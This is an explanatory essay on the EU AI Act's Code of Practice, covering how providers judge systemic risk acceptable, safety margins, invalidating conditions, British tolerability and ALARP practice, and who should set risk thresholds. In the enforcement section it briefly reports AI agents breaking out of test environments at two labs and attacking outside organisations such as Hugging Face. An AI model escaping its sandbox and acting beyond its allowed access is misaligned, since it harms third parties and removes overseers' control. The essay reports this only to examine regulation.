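# Acceptable systemic risk from AI models: safety margins and reasonably foreseeable circumstances

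## Systemic risk and the decision the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Before releasing a new model in the EU, a provider that follows the Code must tell the AI Office in writing whether the systemic risk from the model is acceptable, and why. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers.

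The question comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ("the Code"). Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the steps a provider should follow to reach its answer and the documents in which it should defend that answer.

### The models and the risks

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, an exception that became contentious in the autumn of 2026.

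Most general-purpose models fall outside the systemic-risk rules, which lawmakers reserved for models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to measure directly, Article 51 adds a presumption based on the amount of computation used in training. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations on numbers with a decimal point), regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ such operations a second, would reach that total in under two weeks. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The threshold helps determine which providers must judge whether their models' systemic risk is acceptable, but it has no bearing on how much risk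 is acceptable.

Risk in the Act means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under Article 3(65) a risk is *systemic* if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
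- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the people who use the result.

The second condition is oddly worded, in that a pandemic that began with a model's help would count because of its effect on the market, presumably because the Act's legal basis is as single-market legislation. The definition also contains the first use of "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot consider only harms that have already happened.

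Samwald and colleagues name four "specified" systemic risks that every provider under the Code must assess. The first is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, or contributes to an accident with such materials. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. They describe two ways a model can increase the CBRN and cyber offence risks. It can lower the barrier for people who could not have done the harm before, or it can increase the damage that already capable people can do.

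Besides these four risks, a provider must look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The drafters suggest areas to consider, including economic security, democratic processes and non-human welfare.

### From identifying a risk to proceeding

A provider does the full assessment at least once before placing a model on the market, and again when something has materially undermined its earlier reasoning. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as after a given amount of training compute. The full assessment has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a company has trained a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in software.

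The company first identifies the risks (Commitment 2 of the Code). It includes cyber offence regardless of what the model can do, because cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks. The company writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find a way into hospital networks and then repeat the attack on hundreds of hospitals.

The next step is analysis (Commitment 3). The company collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It tests the model on set tasks and in open-ended trials meant to find unexpected behaviour. It then models how the model's abilities could lead to harm and estimates how probable and how severe that harm is. Analysis continues after release, when the company monitors the model.

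The third step, under Measure 4.1, is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In its general risk document, the company has already defined *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of risk described at least in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company has to use tiers for the four specified risks, but it may use another kind of criterion for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. It compares its findings with these criteria and includes a *safety margin*, an allowance for what the assessment may have missed and for what may change. It has to judge each risk separately and also the overall systemic risk, so a model could in principle be acceptable on every individual risk but not overall.

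Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must act before going further. It can withhold the model, restrict access, or withdraw a version that is already out. It adds mitigations, which in the hospital case might mean filters that block requests for working attack code, or access for vetted users only. It then identifies, analyses and judges the risks again.

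Under the Code, the decision depends on the risk that remains with mitigations in place, so a model that could do great damage without its safeguards may still pass if the provider can show that the safeguards hold. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch, reports remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She acknowledged that companies' warnings about their own systems might be marketing, but said that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a stricter rule than the Code's, which her office supervises, unless "very dangerous" already takes the safeguards into account.

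### The Framework and the Model Report

The provider explains its reasoning to the AI Office in two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers how the provider manages systemic risk across its models. In it the provider describes and justifies its acceptance criteria, outlines the mitigations each tier would require, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The provider must also state who within the company is responsible for what. It finalises the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and reviews it at least every twelve months from release.

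The Safety and Security Model Report concerns one model (or several, if their assessments are too entangled to separate). It holds the test results, the risk estimates, a description of the safeguards with their known limitations, and any available reports by outside evaluators. Its core is Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", which has three points:

1. The provider gives "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and includes details of the safety margins it has built in.
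2. The provider names "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".
3. The provider describes how it took the decision to proceed, including whether outsiders had a say and what part independent evaluators played.

Point 1 is an argument that the model is safe enough, and point 2 is the provider's own account of the conditions that would defeat that argument, which might be called its *invalidating conditions*. If one of them occurs, the provider has grounds to reopen the Model Report.

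A provider whom the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must already give the reasons for proceeding and describe how the model changes the wider risk landscape. Test data can wait for the full report, which shows how much weight the drafters put on justifying the decision to proceed.

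The public sees only summaries of both documents. Providers remove sensitive material and publish only as much as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a number for acceptable risk, although the drafters were exact about other things. A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and it must secure its model against outside attackers equivalent to roughly ten experienced professionals with up to EUR 1 million to spend. But the example of a quantitative risk estimate that Samwald and colleagues give is "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", and the provider supplies the values. The provider may also use no figures and call a risk "moderate" or "critical". The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that providers use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it does not define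 "acceptable". The provider therefore chooses the standard, defends the choice, and applies the standard to its own product. The check is the AI Office, which reads the defence and can find it inadequate.

### Legal standing and signatories

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents it as an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, has also confirmed this. Providers that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a provider could follow every measure and still be found to have broken the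 Act.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Article 55 of the Act, which sets the binding duties, requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. It does not use the word "acceptable". The acceptance decision, the safety margin and the list of invalidating conditions all come from the Code, so a non-signatory could try to satisfy Article 55 with a quite different argument. Providers can rely on the Code only until European technical standards take effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

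The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The number of signatories overstates the reach of the Safety and Security chapter, which matters only to the few providers with models at the frontier. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models.

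### The AI Office's powers and their use so far

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require mitigations, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum as EUR 15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement does not start until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

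The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office, so his date is probably more accurate. One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

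It is a little unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes information requests under the Act as legally binding, and Article 91 requires each one to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that for AI systems, as distinct from models, nobody has to answer a simple request. The leading companies all replied.

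Over the summer, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this the first public mention of the recall power in connection with actual incidents.

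The agents had escaped during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that break out of a test environment. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The same article suggests that this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Signatories of the Code would be in a weaker position to contest it, at least politically, because they have committed to managing systemic risk over the model's whole life, including development before release.

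On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists a few days later that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the new questions as covering the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. As of early December 2026 there was no public report of a formal investigation, a compulsory model evaluation or a fine, although some outlets were calling the AI Office's inquiries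 an investigation by October.

The AI Office may not be able to test a provider's justification independently. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain and other organisations. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Their objection applies fairly strongly to Measure 7.2, under which the provider sets the standard, writes the argument and lists what would defeat that argument.

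## What makes a risk acceptable, and who decides

The Code does not define "acceptable", but British safety regulators have used the word in a fairly exact sense since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments, and revised the guidelines after a second inquiry examined them. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes between several words that people often confuse.

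### Acceptable, tolerable and safe

In HSE's usage, people *tolerate* a risk when they are willing to live with it to get some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly. They don't ignore the risk, and they expect whoever controls it to keep reducing it where possible. A risk is *acceptable* when people are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". It is *broadly acceptable* when it is so small that demanding further improvements that cost money would be unreasonable, as long as the existing precautions stay in place.

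The Code's "acceptable" is closer to HSE's "tolerable". A provider must keep monitoring risks it has found acceptable, which would make little sense if people were content to take them as they are.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a British procedure for assessing military equipment, uses "acceptable" for the final verdict on a risk. The verdict depends on both the size of the risk and whether the project has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A tolerable risk is acceptable if the project has done so and unacceptable if it has not. Two systems with the same level of risk can therefore get different verdicts if one team skipped a reasonably practicable precaution.

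A risk is *accepted* when a person or body decides to tolerate it. Under the University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on autonomous systems, approval depends on the approving bodies accepting the risk that remains after mitigation. A company can accept a risk that is not acceptable, for instance because a rival is about to release a similar product. When a provider decides to proceed with a model, it accepts the risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it, and Measure 7.2 requires it to argue that the risk is also acceptable.

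A system can be called *safe* even if some risk remains. HSE starts from the premise that there is no such thing as nil risk, and the Ministry of Defence writes of systems that are "tolerably safe". In this sense, calling a model safe means claiming that its remaining risk is tolerable, and the strength of that claim depends on how well the tolerable level was chosen.

### Fixed limits

The simplest way to set an acceptable level of risk is to name a number. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this rule in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, where they review how other industries set limits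 and what AI companies could learn from them.

The best-known British limits are for an individual's yearly risk of death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The upper limit applies to the risk from any one large plant. Koessler and colleagues give both figures as risks of death "per plant-year", which a reader could mistake for the chance that a plant kills somebody in a given year.

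Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a risk exactly at the upper limit of 10⁻⁴ a year. The plant would then cause about one death a year on average. If the limit instead applied to the chance that the plant killed anyone at all, a fatal year would occur only once in 10,000 years on average. An AI provider that borrowed "10⁻⁴" from the nuclear industry would have to specify whether it meant the risk to one person or the risk of any death anywhere, because the two differ greatly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

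Limits in other countries apply to different events. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares risk management in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. It reports that American and French nuclear regulators limit the chance of reactor failure, and that the French limit is ten times stricter.

| Where it applies | Limit | Event counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
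| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Koessler and colleagues |
| Any large UK industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of a given member of the public (maximum tolerable) | HSE |
| New UK nuclear power stations | 1 in 100,000 a year | Death of a given member of the public (benchmark) | HSE |
| UK, broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | Death of an individual from a particular cause | HSE |
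| US nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Reactor failure (core damage) | Behrens and Özcan |
| French nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Reactor failure | Behrens and Özcan |

HSE chose its numbers by comparing risks. It set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year because it observed that this was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter, and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. A risk of 1 in a million is about the risk of a fatal electric shock at home, which does not change how anyone behaves.

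This reasoning, from the risks people already run to the risks they should be willing to run, goes back at least to a 1969 article by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Its weakness is that people may run a risk because they have no choice or have never heard of it. HSE itself observed that people want risks imposed by others to be far lower than those they choose to take.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in a fixed limit on risk. A company that has named its limit in advance cannot decide after an assessment that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, such as expected deaths, and allocate its safety budget accordingly. It also remains free to find the cheapest way of getting below the limit. But these advantages depend on a credible estimate of the risk, and the most capable AI models have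 caused few past incidents on which to base one. A company whose product launch depends on a low estimate also has a strong incentive to produce one, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions for now, but not determine them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that has met a fixed limit has no reason to reduce risk further unless something else requires it to. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

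HSE combines this duty with its two numerical limits. No ordinary benefit can justify an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, and the regulator need not ask for further reductions if the risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP, and the closer it is to the upper limit, the more the operator has to spend for a given improvement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* uses the same three regions for major hazards at chemical sites.

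The "gross disproportion" test makes ALARP stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The Ministry of Defence suggests valuing the prevention of one death at about £1 million, although it concedes that the figure is debatable. Suppose a safeguard costs £3 million and would prevent two deaths over the life of a system. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it because the benefit is worth only £2 million. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to install it, since the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. The Ministry also rules out using project budgets to justify omitting a safeguard.

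British regulators seem content with the scheme. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, still treats tolerability of risk as central to its decisions. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind its tolerability framework.

The main attraction of ALARP for AI is that it adapts without anyone amending a rule. If a new safeguard becomes cheap, ALARP requires its use. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues find the principle vague and think it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

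To judge whether a safeguard's cost is disproportionate, an AI provider has to know roughly how much risk the safeguard removes, and that is often unclear. When the calculation fails, the usual fallback is good practice, meaning what competent firms in the industry already do. The Ministry of Defence warns that this "may be a weak and inappropriate justification", and that a practice can be universal without being good. If every leading AI company relied on the same inadequate filter, they would all pass a test based on good practice.

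ALARP also cannot establish on its own that a risk is small enough. An operator may have done everything practicable and still be left with an intolerable risk. In that case, the Ministry tells project teams to consider redesigning the system or accepting less capability. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to withhold the model or release a weaker one.

### Weighing risk against benefit

People run risks because they want something in return, so it seems natural to ask whether the benefit is worth the risk. HSE described how this calculation would work for a nuclear programme. The analyst lists the possible accidents, from minor ones to a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and estimates the cost of each in money. The cost includes the lives lost, with an addition because society minds many deaths at once more than the same number spread out. It also includes the emergency response,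 the loss of plant and land, and social and political disruption. The analyst multiplies each accident's cost by its probability and adds up the results. Society can then compare the total, which HSE called the *detriment*, with the value of the electricity.

HSE thought it could not do this in practice, so it made comparisons with other large hazards instead. One was the chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where it put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Another was flooding in London, where the designers of the Thames Barrier had aimed to keep the chance below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from these cases that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that Britain would tolerate, and that society might reasonably want a lower figure where it had a choice, as with nuclear power.

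According to Koessler and colleagues, few regulators have attempted a systematic calculation. Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated how much benefit society should get for each death it risks, using aviation as the model because it has good data and an excellent safety record. They measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this measure would suit AI, because a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in revenue. The measure would probably also make AI look more beneficial than it is, since revenue reflects what customers gain and leaves out people who are exposed to the risk but never bought the product.

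The strongest objection to weighing risks against benefits is that the total benefit may outweigh the total risk while the people who bear the risk gain nothing. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers those who live below it and supplies people further away. A model that helps software companies but is also useful to criminals who attack hospitals divides risks and benefits in a similar way. Still, regulators would find it hard to avoid weighing altogether. A regulator that ignored benefits would have no reason to permit any risk, and ALARP already relies on comparing costs with lives.

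### How far measurement can settle the question

All of these methods involve a choice that does not come from data, so many people have concluded that acceptability is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. When HSE extended its approach to work activities in general in 2001, Bill Callaghan, the chair of the Health and Safety Commission, said that it had to "balance ethical, social, economic and scientific considerations", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

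Actual limits largely support this view. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths, in which the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A chance of 1 in a million is acceptable under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, whereas even 1 in a billion is unacceptable under the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the gap may reflect the different activities, since some risks cost more to reduce than others.

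People can agree on the facts about a risk and still disagree about how much safety to require. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into the planned nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted to limit the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000 a year. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had the same evidence and agreed with him on the facts, but it kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general and adopted his figure only as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

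Many regulators set the same limit on the risk to an individual, 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues think that most regulators reviewed and copied one another's limits, so the agreement is weak evidence that there is a correct limit to discover.

The claim goes too far, however, if it means that any risk can be called acceptable. A model with a 10 percent chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths would exceed every limit in this section, and a provider could not defend it by saying that people's values differ. Measuring risks can also reveal inconsistent standards, such as when a company spends heavily to prevent a small risk and neglects a greater one. And if two versions of a model are equally useful and cost the same, people can prefer the less dangerous one without a theory of value.

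That last case illustrates a more general argument, made by Baruch Fischhoff and his co-authors in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, that people accept options and that a risk is only one feature of an option. Whether a model's risk is acceptable therefore depends on the alternatives, such as releasing it only to vetted users or delaying release for three months to build better safeguards. A provider that compares an immediate full release only with no release leaves out the alternatives most likely to weaken its argument.

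Measuring risk also involves a value judgement. When the evidence is poor, the assessor has to decide whether it would be worse to stop a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main trade-offs in setting a limit. The decision affects both the limit and the risk estimate that the provider compares with it.

### Harms to fundamental rights

Some people would object that no benefit can justify harm to fundamental rights. A person still has a right not to suffer discrimination even if a model speeds up drug research. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numerical limits fit best with a utilitarian ethic, which puts outcomes and general welfare above individual liberties. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* similarly notes that society may want to control some risks because they offend its sense of equity and fairness.

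Taken strictly, the objection rules out any chance of violating a fundamental right. That would ground all aircraft, because every flight puts the right to life at some risk, and it would also forbid most public services. The objection is much more plausible as a demand for an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the benefits, and British safety regulation already has one. Above HSE's upper limit, an employer must reduce the risk even if doing so puts it out of business. Regulators can also protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

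The rest of the objection is mostly about measurement. Regulators can count deaths, but they have no agreed unit for discrimination or for damage to democratic debate, so a limit on these harms would have to describe an outcome that the provider must prevent. The Code allows this, because a provider may use criteria other than tiers for risks outside the four it specifies. Consent, which Koessler and colleagues list as another possible basis for acceptability, helps little with systemic risks, because most of the people exposed will never have used the model and nobody can ask them all.

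### Adding risks together

A limit on one risk is a poor guide to the total risk. As a purely illustrative example, suppose a model has four independent risks, one for each of the Code's specified categories, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster in a given year. Each risk might sound reassuringly low, but the chance of at least one disaster from this model is about 4 in 10,000. If companies have 30 such models on the market, there are 120 independent risks. The chance that none of them leads to a disaster is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 120 times, or about 0.988. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 1.2 percent a year, and about 11 percent over ten years.

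Other industries deal with this by setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it up. American regulators used to set three limits for rocket launches (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If regulators wanted to keep the combined risk from the 30 models at 1 in 10,000 a year, each of the 120 risks would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million.

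The sum depends heavily on the assumption of independence. HSE noted that programmers working independently on the same task sometimes make similar mistakes, so a back-up system can fail along with the original. AI models built in similar ways could share weaknesses too. If all 30 models always failed together, the chance of a disaster in a given year would fall back to 4 in 10,000, but each disaster would involve all 30. The sum can also count the same harm twice, because a criminal who could have used any of several models needs only one. This is one reason companies prefer to look at the risk a model adds to what is already available.

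The Code requires an assessment of a model's overall risk, as the Ministry of Defence does for military systems. This covers the combined risk when one model poses four risks, but not the combined risk from thirty models.

Deciding model by model whether risk is acceptable makes sense because a company can withhold, restrict or recall a model. A limit for each company would catch one that spread its risk over many models, but it would also allow a company with one model to run ten times the risk per model of a company with ten. The public is exposed to risk from the whole industry, and it makes no difference to them which company's model contributed to a disaster.

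HSE faced the same problem with nuclear reactors. In 1988 it proposed that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from all modern reactors together, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had dropped this combined limit, because competing utilities would propose new stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. It applied its limit to each plant instead, and left the total to a broad judgement about what society gained from nuclear power. It still insisted that there was a maximum number of reactors Britain could tolerate.

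Both of HSE's difficulties apply at least as much to AI, where designs change within months. An industry total is probably unworkable as a rule for individual releases, but someone should set each model's limit with the total in mind, and tighten it as the number of models grows. A provider cannot do this because it does not know its competitors' risks in any detail. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies took one another's expected models into account, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The AI Office is better placed to set the limits because it receives every signatory's unredacted reports.

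### Who should set the level

The Code lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan found that in the four industries they studied, government agencies usually define that level and companies have to demonstrate that their products meet it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* state that nobody in Britain may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the regulator. A provider needs no such permission before releasing an AI model in the EU.

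*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of expert opinion on this question in the literature discussed here. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and other institutions. The survey defines a "threshold" as a predefined point above which further mitigations are necessary, so the term covers more than limits on acceptable risk.

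| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest of the 98. Participants largely agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). They were much less sure how to justify a limit on risk. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each got mild support (about 0.6), while basing the limit on the risks people take in everyday life scored −0.02. Participants were neutral on average (0.00) about whether a company should be barred from releasing a system solely because it exceeds a risk threshold.

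These results warrant some caution. Fewer than 130 people answered the question about who should set thresholds, nearly half of those who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the survey took place before the Code was final. Schuett and colleagues also note that they did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have suggested that they are. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide enough that a somewhat different sample would probably not have reversed their order.

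The survey did not measure how much risk the public would tolerate. A parallel public consultation had only 45 self-selected participants, and its questions were about how to design thresholds.

Providers know their models best, which helps them estimate how large a risk is. But that knowledge gives them no special insight into how much risk other people should bear, and they profit from a high limit. There are still serious reasons to let them decide. They can revise a criterion within weeks when a new ability appears. A regulator that fixed a number too early might fix the wrong one, and the AI Office's limited staff may not be able to check the estimates behind it.

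The Ministry of Defence warns its project teams that they may be tempted to respond to a failed criterion by changing it, even though they do not sell the equipment. AI providers face the same temptation with much more money at stake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone has analysed the risks. The Code follows the same order. This helps with a provider's first model but less with the next, because by then the provider knows which criteria its models are likely to fail.

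A regulator can hold all competitors to the same level of risk, so that no company loses business by being careful. It also answers to elected governments, at least indirectly. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk limits now, but still consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. HSE set limits, but held that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, because the people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in whether it is tolerable.

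A common objection, raised by some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, is that the public does not understand the technology. That is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate probabilities, but a weaker reason not to ask what chance of a disaster people would accept in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software, provided that someone explains the options honestly. HSE did roughly this when it set out its figures and reasoning for general readers and published the comments it received. The EU public sees any summary of a provider's reasoning only after the provider has chosen the acceptable level of risk.

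It is probably best for a public authority to set the outer limit after open consultation, and for providers to translate that limit into tests for their own models and prove that they meet it. This is close to the practice in aviation and nuclear power. The survey offers only limited support for this arrangement, because participants were neutral about governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds, and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected. Such a panel could advise the authority, but someone would still have to make the decision and be accountable for it.

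The AI Office might set an acceptable level of risk even if nobody formally asks it to. Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000 when deciding about a single power station, and HSE then made his figure the benchmark for every new one. If the AI Office rejects one provider's justification as inadequate and accepts another's, other providers will study the difference, and the weakest justification it has accepted will tend to become the standard.

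## Systemic risk tiers: capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A provider needs a way to tell whether a model stays within the acceptable level of risk, whoever sets that level. Under the Code, providers do this mainly with systemic risk tiers.

### What Measure 4.1 requires of a tier

The rules that Samwald and colleagues drew up require a provider to define measurable systemic risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

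The company whose model is good at finding software flaws might define a low tier as finding known flaws in small programs, and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It may add other elements, such as a risk estimate or the model's *propensities* (how the model tends to behave), but it must include capabilities. A tier defined only as "a 1 percent chance a year of EUR 500 million in damage" would not qualify.

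Defining tiers by capability suits misuse better than loss of control. In misuse, a criminal supplies the bad intentions, so the risk from the model depends mainly on how much it can help him. Whether a model escapes human control depends on whether it tends to try, as well as on its capabilities. A provider would be wise to include propensities in its tiers for loss of control, but the Code leaves this optional.

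A "measurable" tier need not be numerical. A provider could presumably ask a panel of experts whether the model completed a set task. But two competent teams testing the same model ought to reach the same answer, and a tier such as "gives attackers significant help" does not meet this standard unless the provider explains how much help is significant.

Defining a tier that its models have not reached forces the provider to describe a more dangerous model than any it has, and to outline the safeguards that model would need, before it is under pressure to release one. When the provider estimates how soon it will pass the highest tier its models have reached, it can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other providers, but it has to state its assumptions. A weakness of the Code is that it does not limit how far above current models the next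 tier can be. A provider could set the tier so high that no model would reach it for years, and the tier would have no effect until then.

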